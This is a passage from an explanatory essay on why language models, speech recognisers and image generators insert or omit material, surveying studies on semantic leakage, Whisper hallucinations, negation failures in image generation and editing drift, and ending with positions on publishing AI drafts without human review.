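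The formula can't hold indefinitely, because if a model always completes the common prompt correctly, *R* can't exceed 1 and the line must eventually flatten. Within the range they tested, Zhang and colleagues used the fitted lines to predict error rates in models they then fine-tuned on ordinary language. The predictions were off by an average of 8 per cent of the measured rates.

Overshadowing could explain the late fee, because "No mention of fees" is a short phrase, while the rest of the request resembles many library notices, some of which mention fines. It could also explain why such a ban might be harder to follow than Mittal's bans on arbitrary words, though nobody has tested this directly.

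The finding that larger models make more of these errors is surprising, and the evidence for it covers only models with up to 13 billion parameters. For bigger models, Zhang and colleagues give only four answers. In one, GPT-4o correctly said that a dead cat in Schrödinger's box had no chance of being alive, but answered 50 per cent when the prompt described the box at greater length. These examples show that large models can make this error, but not how often they do, and newer models may no longer make it.

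### Stray words and irrelevant documents

Stray material in a draft is sometimes related to a word in the prompt that should not have affected it. *Does Liking Yellow Imply Driving a School Bus?* (Gonen, Blevins and colleagues, 2024) calls this semantic leakage. In the example behind the title, GPT-4o completed "He likes yellow. He works as a" with "school bus driver". When told that the man liked koalas, it gave his favourite food as eucalyptus leaves.

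They wrote 109 such prompts and compared the answers with those to matching prompts that lacked the stray word. If the word made no difference, the answer to the prompt containing it would be closer to the word in meaning than the other answer about half of the time. For GPT-4o it was closer 70 to 85 per cent of the time, depending on how they measured similarity, and all 13 models were above 50 per cent. In the Llama families, instruction-tuned models generally leaked more than the pretrained versions.

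*Guilt by Association* (Chen, West and Gonen, 2026) also tested prompts that linked the word to a different person, as in "Henry likes koalas. Michael's favorite food is". The word still leaked into the completions of all nine models, which rules out explaining the school bus driver as a guess about a man who likes yellow. Four of the models leaked more than when both sentences were about the same person. Eight of the nine were small, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the other was Gemini 2.5 Flash.

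Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, found leakage in newer and larger models. They gave each model a secret word, told it not to mention or hint at the word, and asked for a story. A second model then had to pick which of two stories matched a given word. It picked correctly 78 per cent of the time with stories by Claude Opus 4.6, compared with the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When the secret was "lighthouse", Opus wrote about an old man who climbs a spiral staircase to polish a great lens.

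The secret word never appeared in any story, so the models followed the literal ban. GPT-5.4 scored 42 per cent, significantly below chance, which suggests that its stories steered away from the word's meaning. Most models' stories also steered away when the prompt told the models to avoid everything associated with the word. With the secret word "patience", for example, Opus wrote about a man smashing plates and speeding. A library notice could similarly leave out the word "fees" as instructed and still add that borrowing is free.

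Leakage depended on how much the model had to invent. Short jokes had none, and in five-paragraph essays only one of the five main models, Llama 4, clearly leaked. A notice with prescribed contents is more like an essay than a story, so the library should expect less leakage than a novelist would.

Irrelevant documents can lower accuracy more than single words can. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) added different kinds of text to 11 sets of test questions. Gemini 2.5 Pro's average score was 77.8 without additions, 70.8 with a random document, and 62.5 with an unrelated chat. It fell to 48.0 with a misleading passage written to resemble the question. The scores measure correct answers and don't show whether the added text reappeared in the output.

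Irrelevant text affects some later models less, at least in logic puzzles. In *QMFOL* (2026), GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 lost less accuracy than other models when a puzzle included 20 irrelevant rules. Most of the open models in *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) stayed accurate with 32 such rules, and at least three made no errors with 128. Puzzle rules are tidier than web pages, so these results may not carry over to a model that writes from search results.

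### Stock phrases and words nobody spoke

Models also repeat whole phrases they have seen many times. When Holtzman and West asked for a short joke, Opus 4.6 wrote that scientists don't trust atoms "because they make up everything" for 11 of the 15 secret words. A familiar phrase can even override an explicit instruction. MemoTrap, a test Zhang and colleagues used in 2025, includes requests to end a well-known proverb with an unusual word. Llama-2-7b-chat, a small model from 2023, did so only 28.8 per cent of the time.

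Zhang and colleagues compare overshadowing with an earlier finding by Carlini and colleagues that the amount a model memorises rises with the logarithm of how often a text appears in training, how long it is and how large the model is. This would make common proverbs and standard notices more likely to resurface than rare ones. The finding doesn't show how often current models insert memorised passages into drafts where they don't belong.

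Speech recognition is a cleaner test, because the correct transcript of a recording without speech is blank. Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022, combines a network that processes sound with a language model that writes the transcript. In *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, Zolkepli (2026) ran the large-v3 version on recordings without speech. It wrote words for 61.9 per cent of 42 clips of room noise and for 97 per cent of 600 clips of music. Zolkepli attributes this to the language model defaulting to its most probable text when the sound provides little information.

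Whisper's most common additions include "Thanks for watching" and subtitle credits, which *Investigation of Whisper ASR Hallucinations Induced by Non-Speech Audio* (2025) connects with training on video transcripts. Other additions fit the conversation. In *Does Whisper understand Swiss German?* (2024), one speaker described her mother's death, and Whisper added a sentence in German that ended "My wife, whom I loved so much." Four of that study's 16 transcribed conversations contained invented sentences.

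Ordinary speech produces far fewer hallucinations. Zolkepli cites a 2024 study by Koenecke and colleagues, who ran more than 13,000 clips through Whisper and found invented phrases or sentences in about 1 per cent. About 38 per cent of these inventions were harmful, for instance because they described violence. Inventions were more common when speakers paused for longer, as people with aphasia, a language disorder, often do. Whisper is an old system by now, but the fault still matters because large-v3 has about 4.6 million downloads a month.

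### Verbal habits from post-training

Post-training can also create habits. In late 2025, ChatGPT began to mention goblins unusually often. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of the word rose by 175 per cent after the launch of GPT-5.1, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. The company later traced much of this to "Nerdy", one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. Nerdy produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of its mentions of goblins. By those figures, such mentions were about 78 times as frequent in Nerdy responses as in others.

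Nerdy's system prompt called for playful language but didn't mention goblins. To find out where the goblins came from, OpenAI compared training outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with outputs for the same tasks that didn't. A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style gave higher scores to the outputs with those words in 76.2 per cent of the datasets checked.

As training went on, mentions of goblins also became more common in responses without the Nerdy prompt, at nearly the same relative rate. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because developers reuse a model's outputs as training examples. Those outputs mentioned goblins, so the next round of training made such mentions more likely. OpenAI found many examples that mentioned goblins in the training data for GPT-5.5, which mentioned them more than GPT-5.4 had, although GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality.

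This is unusually good evidence because OpenAI could examine the rewards, the training data and the outputs together. But it inferred the spread from these patterns and reported no experiment in which it retrained a model without the reward. The goblins were mostly harmless, but if training rewarded friendly closing lines or extra practical details, those habits could spread in the same way and be much harder to notice.

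### Distinguishing the prompt from training

The main objection to this view is that a lot of apparently unrelated material comes from text the user can't see or has forgotten. A chat product may add a system prompt, search results or notes from earlier conversations. If a search returned another library's web page with a charge of 20 pence a day, the model could have copied the late fee from that page without relying on any habit from training.

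Prompts can also cause errors that look like gaps in the model's knowledge to someone who sees only the answer. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, asked models to assess claims with and without a citation. Made-up citations raised GPT 5.4 mini's error rate on true claims from 17.6 to 37.3 per cent.

The objection is right about many individual cases, but it can't explain Whisper's transcripts of silence or the goblins in responses without the Nerdy prompt. Semantic leakage depends on both the prompt and training, because the model learned in training to associate the prompt's word "yellow" with school buses.

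The way to separate them is to change one part of the request, generate many new drafts and count how often the stray material appears. For the late fee, the library could make these changes:

| Change | Likely source if the fee becomes much rarer |
|---|---|
| Turn off web search and saved memory, and start a new chat | A retrieved page or an earlier conversation |
| Use the developer interface with no system prompt | Hidden instructions |
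| Delete "no mention of fees" | The word "fees" in the request |
| Ask for a swimming pool's notice instead, with the same hours | An association between libraries and fees |

One new draft is not enough, because sampling alone could make the fee disappear. Suppose it appears in 12 of 100 drafts from the original request and in 3 of 100 after a change. The estimated effect is 9 percentage points, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 2 to 16. Replacing a deleted document with neutral text of the same length also helps, since a shorter prompt could itself make a difference. *QMFOL* ran a similar check, adding 600 tokens of unimportant text to puzzles without irrelevant rules. This had little effect on Qwen3-32B, so the irrelevant rules were the main cause of its errors.

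### Remedies

If training teaches models to add material, developers can remove the examples and rewards that encourage it. OpenAI dropped the reward that favoured mentions of goblins, and it filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had already started training, so OpenAI also told the model not to mention goblins in the prompt for its programming tool.

Filtering can also remove examples that a model needs. Developers often train new speech recognisers on Whisper's transcripts after deleting the ones with invented text. Zolkepli argues that the new model then never learns to write nothing when the audio is silent. Adding silent recordings to the training data helps, but one version of Whisper trained this way left out too much real speech. It produced words for only 16.7 per cent of the silent clips but recovered just 41.1 per cent of common phrases that were in the audio,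 compared with 69.8 per cent for the original.

Zolkepli therefore trained Whisper on both silence and synthetic recordings of the phrases it tends to invent. The best version wrote words for 2.4 per cent of the silent clips and transcribed 82.7 per cent of the phrases. It still wrote words for 47.8 per cent of a harder set of real recordings without speech, down from 99.9 per cent. Training against insertions caused omissions in the overcautious version, as it did in CTRL, which made fewer unsupported statements but often failed to respond to the conversation.

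Another approach is to train models to rely on the text they receive. Longpre and colleagues added examples with swapped names to the training data, so that a model could answer correctly only by reading the passage. This reduced reliance on memory and improved results on unfamiliar datasets by 4 to 7 per cent. Lee and colleagues instead rewarded a model for identifying the useful information in a cluttered prompt. This raised the average score of Qwen3-4B, a small model, from 24.6 to 33.4 on prompts with misleading passages. Rewarding only correct answers raised it almost as much, to 31.5, while fine-tuning on worked examples lowered it to 16.7.

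A model that relies more on its documents will also repeat more of their errors. Most of the models in Jeripity Venkata's experiment already followed a lone false sentence almost every time, so for them this training might do more harm than good. Researchers have also tried adjusting the attention heads that seem to favour either memory or the document. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites evidence that these heads can swap roles when the conflict changes slightly, which makes adjusting any one of them unreliable.

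Contrastive decoding leaves the model unchanged and alters how the program chooses each token. The program runs the model twice, once with the full prompt *X* and once with a version *X*′ that lacks the important part. It then favours tokens that the missing part made more likely:

$$
\mathrm{score}(y)=\log p(y\mid X)-\log p(y\mid X')
$$

Suppose the model has reached Saturday's closing time in the notice. With the timetable in the prompt, it gives "5" a probability of 50 per cent and "1" 40 per cent. Without the timetable, the figures are 60 and 5 per cent. Ordinary decoding would most often choose "5", a common closing time. But the timetable made "1" eight times as likely and "5" slightly less likely, so the contrastive score favours "1", the correct time. The program considers only tokens that were reasonably likely before this scoring, because otherwise a very rare word could get the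 highest score.

Zhang and colleagues built a version called CoDA, which looks for the words in a prompt that the model is neglecting and removes them to make *X*′. It raised Llama-2-7b-chat's score on the proverbs from 28.8 to 41.9 per cent. On questions about passages with swapped names, the score rose from 8.5 to 26.8 per cent, so the model still got nearly three-quarters of them wrong. The team tested CoDA only on that model and Mistral-7b, both small and now old.

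The method needs extra runs of the model and access to its token probabilities, which users of a chat product don't normally have. It also strengthens the influence of source material in the prompt whether that material is good or bad. If the prompt contains another library's web page, subtracting the predictions made without that page makes the other library's late fee more likely to appear.

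## Why image generators leave out what was asked for and add what was not

The library's picture had a red bicycle instead of a green one, and a sign covered in garbled letters although the request was for no lettering. Limited capacity and habits from training, the two explanations for faults in text, only partly fit pictures. Older image generators left out objects as prompts named more of them, but the more likely cause was competition between words for the same parts of the picture. Habits from training explain many additions. Some faults have no close parallel in text, since image generators often draw what they were told to leave out and can blend two familiar kinds of picture into one that never existed.

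### From the prompt to the picture

An image generator cannot follow an instruction that its text encoder has lost. Early versions of Stable Diffusion, an open image generator released in 2022, used the text encoder from CLIP, a model that learned to match pictures with captions. This encoder takes at most 77 tokens, including a start and an end marker, and software often cuts off the rest without warning. An instruction beyond that point has no effect, no matter how many times the user retries. Users can quickly test for this fault by moving the instruction to the front of the prompt.

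The limit on prompt length still affects research. Abraham, Alirezaie and Rahnama (2026), in *LogicVal*, had to score pictures with an extended version of CLIP because their prompts were too long for the standard one. Hu, Bell and Zheng (2026), in *GenOlympiad*, excluded prompts from a model's score if they were too long for its encoder. Many newer generators use a language model as the encoder and accept far longer prompts. The library's picture request is only about a dozen words, so length cannot explain the red bicycle.

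CLIP's encoder is also weak on word order. It was trained to pick the right caption for a picture from a large batch, and captions in a batch rarely differ only in word order. It therefore had little need to distinguish "a green bicycle and a red hat" from "a red bicycle and a green hat", or to learn the word "no". *NegT2IBench* (Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues, 2026) cites a study in which models of the CLIP family performed near chance on captions with negations.

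Cross-attention then connects the words to places in the picture. It is the attention operation used in text models, except that the queries come from patches of the unfinished picture and the keys come from the prompt. The weights for each patch again add up to one, so more weight on one word leaves less for the others. If "bicycle" gets most of the weight almost everywhere, including the area where a child should be, the child may not appear. Cross-attention also does not itself link "green" to "bicycle"; that link depends on how well the encoder has combined the two words. If the link is weak, "green" may colour the grass or a child's shirt, while the bicycle gets a colour that was common in the training pictures.

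With guidance, the program estimates the noise at each step both with the prompt and without it, then exaggerates the difference:

$$
\hat\varepsilon=\varepsilon_{\text{uncond}}+w\,(\varepsilon_{\text{cond}}-\varepsilon_{\text{uncond}})
$$

At *w* = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at *w* = 1 the program uses the prompted estimate unchanged. Elfatairy and colleagues ran two variants of Stable Diffusion 1.5 at *w* values of 7.5 and 9. If the estimates for one point are 0.20 without the prompt and 0.25 with it, a *w* of 7.5 gives 0.575. Contrastive decoding in text models works on the same principle.

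Raising *w* usually makes requested objects more likely to appear, but it also makes the pictures less varied. High values produce harsh colours and distorted shapes, because the combined estimate goes beyond anything the network learned to produce. Guidance also amplifies the encoder's mistakes. If the encoder gives "no lettering" almost the same numbers as "lettering", a higher *w* pushes the picture towards lettering.

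Some programs have a separate box for a negative prompt, which replaces the estimate made without a prompt with an estimate for the unwanted thing. The library would type "lettering" there, not "no lettering". Elfatairy and colleagues point out that this steers the picture away from unwanted content without requiring the model to interpret a negation.

### Missing objects and misplaced colours

*Repairing Catastrophic-Neglect in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Attention-Guided Feature Enhancement* (Chang, Li and colleagues, 2024) measured how often Stable Diffusion 2.1 got everyday objects wrong, with the pictures judged by hand. The last two columns of the table are calculated on the assumption that each object fails independently of the others.

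| Objects in the prompt | Wrong pictures | Expected from the one-object rate | Implied success per object |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 97.5% |
| 2 | 50.4% | 4.9% | 70% |
| 3 | 86.0% | 7.3% | 52% |

Missing objects accounted for all the errors with one object and about 94 per cent of the errors with two or three. In the remaining faulty pictures, features of several objects had merged into one.

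This drop is much steeper than the one in text, where GPT-4o's success on each instruction fell only from 94 to 85 per cent when it had ten to follow. A general limit on capacity is an unlikely cause, because three objects are so few. Competition for attention explains the drop better. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the prompt described a bicycle as "two-wheeled" but did not describe a donut, and the donut was missing from the image. It appeared when the prompt called it "hollow-centered". In another example, a bird did not appear beside a giraffe until the prompt said "eagle".

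Chang and colleagues edited thousands of prompts by hand and found that adding descriptions cut the error rate by 26.9 per cent, while using more specific nouns cut it by 24.6 per cent. They also measured how much attention each object's word received across the picture. The average gap in attention between objects fell from 658 to 232 on their scale when an added description repaired the picture, and rose from 808 to 887 when it didn't. These figures support the competition account but don't prove it, because an object that appears for some other reason will also draw more attention to its word.

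Attend-and-Excite, a 2023 method that Chang and colleagues used for comparison, tries to even out the attention directly. During generation, it finds the requested object with the weakest attention and adjusts the unfinished picture to strengthen it. This requires access to the model's internals. Chang and colleagues' own program, Patcher, changes only the prompt. It looks for missing objects, adds a shape or colour to the prompt or substitutes a more specific noun, and generates the picture again. On three versions of Stable Diffusion, its rate of correct pictures was 10.1 to 16.3 per cent higher than those of the other methods. But these changes can also add details the user didn't ask for, such as making a bird an eagle.

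Current models have much less need of such repairs. GenEval, a test with short prompts such as "a photo of three apples", shows the change. *Mamoda2.5* (2026) gives these scores for two open models, one from 2024 and one from 2025:

| | FLUX.1-dev | Qwen-Image |
|---|---|---|
| Both of two objects present | 81% | 92% |
| Right number of objects | 79% | 89% |
| Right colour for one object | 74% | 88% |
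| Right colour for each of two objects | 47% | 77% |
| Right position | 20% | 76% |

The scores may even be too low, because the program that marks the test is outdated and seems to fail some correct pictures. *EPIC* (2026) had GPT-5.5 re-examine 41 pictures that the program had failed for their number of objects, and GPT-5.5 accepted 35. Image generators therefore now rarely leave out objects requested in short prompts. They also put colours on the wrong object much less often than they used to, though Qwen-Image still failed nearly a quarter of the prompts with two coloured objects.

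### Additions, and a narrower meaning of "hallucination"

A generator has to fill the whole frame, so it fills the parts the prompt doesn't specify with what appeared in similar training pictures. *Evaluating Hallucination in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Qin, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) found that models asked for a table added chairs and cutlery.

Kasaei and Rohban (2025), in *Hallucination as an Upper Bound*, propose keeping the word "hallucination" for additions like these. In their terms, a missing or wrongly drawn item is a failure of alignment. Tests of alignment give a lower bound on quality, because they check only whether the requested things are there. Checking for additions sets an upper bound on what else the picture may contain. They divide additions into three types:

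| Type | Prompt | What the picture adds |
|---|---|---|
| Object | A bowl of apples | Oranges |
| Attribute | A doctor | The doctor is always a man in a white coat |
| Relation | A man and a dog | The man walks the dog on a lead |

They define hallucinated objects as a non-empty set *O*′ in the picture that shares no member with *O*, the set of objects the prompt names.

The proposal draws attention to faults that most tests ignore, but applied literally it would find fault with every picture. A doctor has to be wearing something, and a bicycle has to have a colour, even if the prompt doesn't specify them. Most of Kasaei and Rohban's examples concern what a model does "consistently" or "always", which suggests that the proposal would work better if it covered only details a model adds repeatedly. A single picture of a male doctor would then be acceptable, but a hundred out of a hundred would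 show a bias. Measuring this requires many pictures from the same prompt, and Kasaei and Rohban report no such experiment.

Qin and colleagues use "hallucination" for any mismatch with the prompt, whether something is missing or added. They also tried to settle which additions count as faults, but their human raters could not agree. In the library's picture, they would count both the red bicycle and the lettering as hallucinations, while Kasaei and Rohban would call the bicycle a failure of alignment. The lettering is harder to classify under Kasaei and Rohban's definition because it is an addition that also breaks an instruction.

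Image generators add many objects because those objects usually appear alongside the requested ones in training images. A model trained on many pictures of horses with riders will tend to draw a rider when asked for a horse, much as a text model adds a late fee to a library notice. This could also explain the garbled sign, because photographs of public buildings often include signs. The generator has learned to put letter-like marks on signs but has not always learned to spell.

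Some additions are close to copies of training pictures. In 2023, Carlini and colleagues showed that Stable Diffusion could reproduce some of its training pictures almost exactly when given their captions. They found about a hundred such copies among 175 million generated pictures, mostly of images that appeared many times in the training data. The same process more commonly produces watermarks. Picture agencies print them across previews, so a model trained on many previews can learn the mark as part of how a photograph looks. Early versions of Stable Diffusion sometimes added a distorted Getty Images watermark to new pictures.

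### Pictures between two familiar kinds

Association and copying can't explain a hand with seven fingers, because almost no training picture contains one. *Understanding Hallucinations in Diffusion Models through Mode Interpolation* (Aithal, Maini and colleagues, 2024) offers another explanation. In mode interpolation, the model produces something in the empty space between two modes, which are clusters of similar examples in the training data.

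An experiment with a diffusion model that generates single numbers instead of pictures showed that such a model can produce outputs unlike its training data. The 50,000 training numbers came from three narrow bell curves centred on 1, 2 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.05, so practically none lay near 1.5 or 2.5. Of the 100 million numbers the model generated, a small share fell in these gaps. Such numbers became rarer with more training data and more denoising steps. When the researchers moved the third curve from 3 to 4, far fewer numbers fell in the wider gap.

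The cause lies in the score function, which gives the direction and strength of the push towards likelier values. A diffusion model learns this function when it learns to estimate noise. Near the end of denoising, the correct score between the first two curves is approximately:

$$
s(x)=\frac{d}{dx}\log p(x)\approx
\begin{cases}
(1-x)/\sigma^2 & \text{for } x<1.5\\
(2-x)/\sigma^2 & \text{for } x>1.5
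\end{cases}
$$

With *σ* = 0.05, the score is about −200 just below 1.5, which pushes a number towards 1, and about +200 just above 1.5, which pushes it towards 2. A neural network tends to learn a smoother curve without this jump, so the push near the middle is too weak and some numbers stay there. When Aithal and colleagues replaced the network with the exact score function, no numbers landed in the gaps.

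They next trained a model on small black-and-white pictures with a triangle, a square and a pentagon in separate columns. Each shape appeared half the time, and never more than once in a picture. But about 5 per cent of the pictures the model generated had two of the same shape. Here the blending took place in the network's internal representation of the picture, not in the pixels. When the team trained new models on the output of earlier ones, the share of faulty pictures rose quickly. This is a concern because so many pictures on the web now come from generators.

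In the last experiment, a model trained on 5,000 clear photographs of single hands against a white background produced hands with missing fingers and hands with six to eight. These errors could not have come from training photographs in which hands are small or partly hidden, which is a common explanation. The link to mode interpolation is still only an analogy between repeated shapes and repeated fingers. None of these models took a text prompt, so the experiments don't show how often blending causes faults in a commercial generator.

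The model's own working gives the fault away. At every denoising step, the program can calculate the finished picture that the model currently predicts. For a normal result, the prediction settles well before the end. For a faulty one, it keeps changing. Aithal and colleagues measure this as the variance of the prediction $\hat{x}_0$ over a range of *n* steps:

$$
\mathrm{Hal}(x)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i}\left(\hat{x}_0^{(i)}-\overline{\hat{x}_0}\right)^2
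$$

Discarding the results with the highest variance removed 95 per cent of the faulty numbers and kept 98 per cent of the sound ones. In a manually labelled sample of about 130 pictures of hands, it removed 80 per cent of the faulty pictures and kept 81 per cent of the sound ones. A publisher using this filter would therefore still miss about one faulty hand in five.

### Why "no lettering" can produce lettering

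Image generators handle negation badly, although text models follow bans on particular words fairly reliably. Elfatairy and colleagues gave 11 open models matched prompts such as "a red cup" and "a non-red cup". The pictures met the requirement 85.0 per cent of the time when the prompt asked for a colour and 31.3 per cent when it ruled one out. A picture without the cup counted as a failure in both cases.

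A model that ignored the colour word completely should have done better than that, because the test used ten colours and a cup of a random colour would be non-red about nine times in ten. The word "red" therefore seems to make that colour more likely, even with "non-" in front of it. The effect may be smaller than it looks, because objects have typical colours and the test chose plausible ones to forbid. Elfatairy and colleagues say that a control prompt with no colour word would separate these effects, but they have not run one. Across all their categories, including materials and positions, the picture showed exactly what the prompt forbade in 41.5 per cent of failed requirements.

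In *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) tested open models and three commercial systems: OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image and Midjourney v7. They compared each negated prompt with its positive version, such as a road without an ambulance and the same road with one. Automatic checkers scored how clearly the ambulance appeared in each picture, from 0 to 1. The model's sensitivity to negation was the score for the positive prompt minus the score for the negated one. The best open model scored 0.038, while the OpenAI and Google systems scored about 0.09. Midjourney, tested only on plain negations such as "no" and "not", scored 0.027, the same as the best open model on those prompts.

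The scale makes these numbers look somewhat worse than they are. Open models averaged only about 0.64 for things the prompt did request, so a score near 1 was out of reach. But human judges confirmed the basic result for two open models, FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-2512. In 87.3 per cent of pictures from negated prompts, the thing ruled out was still visible, so the models seem to respond to the noun and largely ignore the "no". They almost never reversed the instruction by showing the ambulance only when told to leave it out. Judges found three such cases in 600.

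Elfatairy and colleagues tested a version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 whose text encoder had special training on negations, and overall accuracy rose only from 14.5 to 14.9 per cent. The two versions also ran with different guidance settings, so this is weak evidence, but it suggests that improving the encoder is not enough and that the part of the model that draws the picture has to learn to handle negations too.

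Wording makes more difference. Gautam and colleagues found that all three open models responded better to an opposite, such as "dirty" for "clean", than to "no" or "not". FLUX.2's sensitivity was 0.058 for opposites and 0.027 for plain negations. OpenAI and Google have since released newer generators than the versions tested, and those may handle "no" better.

### Lettering, counting and long lists of requirements

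Image generators have improved more at lettering than at almost anything else. *FineGRAIN* (2025) found that Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large, the best at short lettering of the open models it tested, succeeded 92 per cent of the time with three tokens, 28 per cent with ten, and never with longer strings. On a test of long passages, *LLaDA-Image* (2026) lists Qwen-Image at 0.943 out of 1 in English and 0.946 in Chinese. OpenAI's GPT-Image-1 scored 0.956 in English but 0.619 in Chinese.

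Models with high average scores can still make serious mistakes. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on Image-Description Prompts* (2026) describes a request for a stone monument engraved with a name, dates and a quotation. Only Gemini 3 Pro Image (Nano Banana Pro) got everything right. Hunyuan 3.0 produced unreadable marks, FLUX.2 put the correct name and dates in the wrong place, and Ideogram 3.0 replaced the dates with an unrelated number. A wrong number would be the worst of these errors for a library that wanted its opening hours in the picture, because the result looks finished.

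Current systems have difficulty mainly with exact requirements and combinations of them. Hu and colleagues built *GenOlympiad* from 801 of the hardest prompts they could devise, such as 23 dice whose top faces add up to 131. A picture passes only if it meets every requirement. The table gives the percentage of pictures that passed, and includes a language model that draws by writing a program.

| | Lettering | Quantities | Hidden calculation | Spatial reasoning | All prompts |
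|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nano Banana Pro | 41.5 | 17.1 | 38.1 | 11.2 | 23.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | 30.4 | 13.2 | 6.5 | 18.4 | 14.9 |
| GPT-Image-2.5, prompt rewritten by GPT-5.6 Sol | 62.2 | 24.3 | 55.8 | 12.5 | 33.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra, writing a program | 65.4 | 40.8 | 58.4 | 26.7 | 40.5 |

Hu and colleagues chose the prompts for their difficulty, so these figures don't show how often generators fail on ordinary requests. The differences between rows are more informative. Rewriting the prompt raised GPT-Image-2.5's score on hidden calculations from 6.5 to 55.8, so much of the failure came from not working out what to draw. Rewriting didn't improve spatial reasoning. The language model that wrote a program did best on quantities, probably because a program can repeat an instruction 23 times, but its pictures were less attractive. The choice of rewriter also matters, since a specialised one,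 PromptEnhancer-32B, left the overall score almost unchanged at 15.1.

*GenOlympiad* also gives a rough test of the view that habits override the prompt. One group of prompts contradicts ordinary expectations, for example by asking for a football team that celebrates coming last. If habit were the main obstacle, this group should be among the hardest. Nano Banana Pro passed 27.8 per cent of these prompts, slightly more than its overall score. The groups may differ in difficulty for other reasons, but habit doesn't appear to be the main problem for the best systems.

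Accuracy drops more sharply when a prompt combines several requirements. Abraham and colleagues asked four models for simple scenes of coloured cubes, cylinders and spheres, with rules such as "every cube object has a sphere object behind it". Human annotators recorded what each picture contained, and a logic program checked it against the rules. The best model satisfied 84 per cent of prompts with one rule but 20 per cent of those with several. If each rule failed independently at the single-rule rate, about 35 per cent of pictures would be correct even with six rules, the most in any prompt. Some kinds of rule were much harder than others, which accounts for part of the shortfall, and the test had few prompts with several rules. Still, the pattern resembles the effect of load on text models.

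Some prompts contained rules that no scene could satisfy, in which case the models were supposed to draw an empty scene. The best model did so only 23 per cent of the time. Otherwise it drew something anyway, which is like a text generator guessing instead of answering "I don't know".

Long prompts increase these risks. *Arena-T2I Hard* (2026) collects prompts with dozens of details that can each be checked separately. A generator that got each of 30 details right 98 per cent of the time would get all 30 right only 55 per cent of the time.

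Rewriting the prompt helped GPT-Image-2.5 greatly, but a language model that expands a short prompt also adds details the user didn't ask for. ChatGPT began rewriting image requests this way with DALL-E 3 in 2023. If the rewritten prompt mentions a sign above the library door, the generator is following its prompt correctly when it draws the sign, though the user may never have seen that prompt.

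### Edits that spread

The library might keep its picture and ask the generator to turn the red bicycle green. This often changes other things too. Xu, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *PaintBench*, tested 11 models with pictures of coloured shapes and instructions that had exactly one correct result, such as recolouring a triangle. A program compared every pixel with the correct answer:

$$
\text{score}=\frac{\text{correctly edited}}{\text{correctly edited}+\text{wrongly edited}+\text{wrongly changed elsewhere}}
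$$

The best model, Google's Nano Banana 2, averaged 17.1 per cent, and OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 averaged 16.3. Small edits can score very low on this measure. A model that recolours a region of 1,000 pixels perfectly but alters 49,000 pixels elsewhere scores 2 per cent.

Xu and colleagues also compared the area that models changed with the area that needed changing, counting only colour differences that a viewer could notice at a glance. When an edit required changing at least 6 per cent of the picture, models typically changed between one and eight times the necessary area. When it required changing less than 0.1 per cent, they changed between 50 and 1,400 times the necessary area, which at the upper end is practically the whole picture. Plain shapes make every stray change easy to detect. In a photograph, a viewer might overlook the same change to a garden but would more easily notice a slight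 change to a child's face.

Editing a picture can change parts that nobody asked to change, because many editing models generate the whole picture again instead of repainting one part. According to *SR-Edit* (2026), the noise they start from can make the entire picture drift from the original. The unwanted changes tend to be scattered in small fragments, while the requested ones are close together. A program can use that difference to find the edited region and protect the rest. A person can do the same by hand. If they asked for a green bicycle, for example, they can cut it out of the new version and paste it into the old one.

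### A better request for the library

A current generator should have little trouble with two children and one green bicycle. The part of the request most likely to fail is "with no lettering", because it puts the word "lettering" into the prompt and relies on the model to act on "no". Describing what should be there, such as "in front of a plain brick wall", avoids the negation and makes a sign less likely. If the program has a box for negative prompts, "lettering" can go there.

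Asking for several pictures also helps. If each has a 75 per cent chance of being right, independently of the others, at least one of four will be right 99.6 per cent of the time. Someone or something still has to look at all four and choose. Extra attempts don't help if the encoder has cut off an instruction, because every attempt will be missing that instruction.

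## The positions on publishing drafts without human review

The library could put its notice and picture on its website without anyone looking at them first. Editors, researchers, judges and lawmakers disagree about whether a publisher may ever do that. Many think a person must read everything, because somebody has to be responsible for it. Some publishers release certain drafts unread, when mistakes would do little harm or a program can check the result. Others doubt that reviewers catch many mistakes the way they read now, and want publishers to trace each claim to a source.

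### Someone has to answer for the text

The argument for reading every draft depends more on responsibility than on error rates. A model can't pay a fine or lose a licence, so whoever signs its text is responsible for its accuracy. In 2023 Judge Kevin Castel, of the federal court in Manhattan, fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 over a brief that cited court decisions ChatGPT had made up. Castel saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but held that existing rules impose "a gatekeeping role on attorneys to ensure the accuracy of their filings". On this reasoning, lawyers would still have that duty if they used a better model, just as they would if they hired a better assistant.

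Fortune (2026) reported in May that the legal analyst Damien Charlotin had catalogued 1,459 legal decisions involving inaccurate AI-generated content. Such cases rose from two or three a month before he began the catalogue, a year earlier, to about five a day by the time of the report.

In May 2026 arXiv, the online archive where many scientists post papers before peer review, announced a one-year ban for authors who submit unchecked model output. Its code of conduct makes each author fully responsible for a paper, "irrespective of how the contents were generated". Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, argued in the announcement that if there is incontrovertible evidence that authors did not check what a model wrote, "we can't trust anything in the paper" (reproduced in FlowingData, 2026).

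404 Media reported that this evidence can be an invented reference or a remark from the model to its user, such as an offer to revise a summary. arXiv searches for these with a detection program and takes complaints from readers. Steinn Sigurðsson, its scientific director, told CERN Courier (2026) that suspended authors can ask to return after the year. In some cases arXiv will then ask that their work has already passed peer review, typically for three submissions. Co-authors share the blame if they agreed to be listed. arXiv would leave a collaboration of thousands to find and punish whoever posted the paper.
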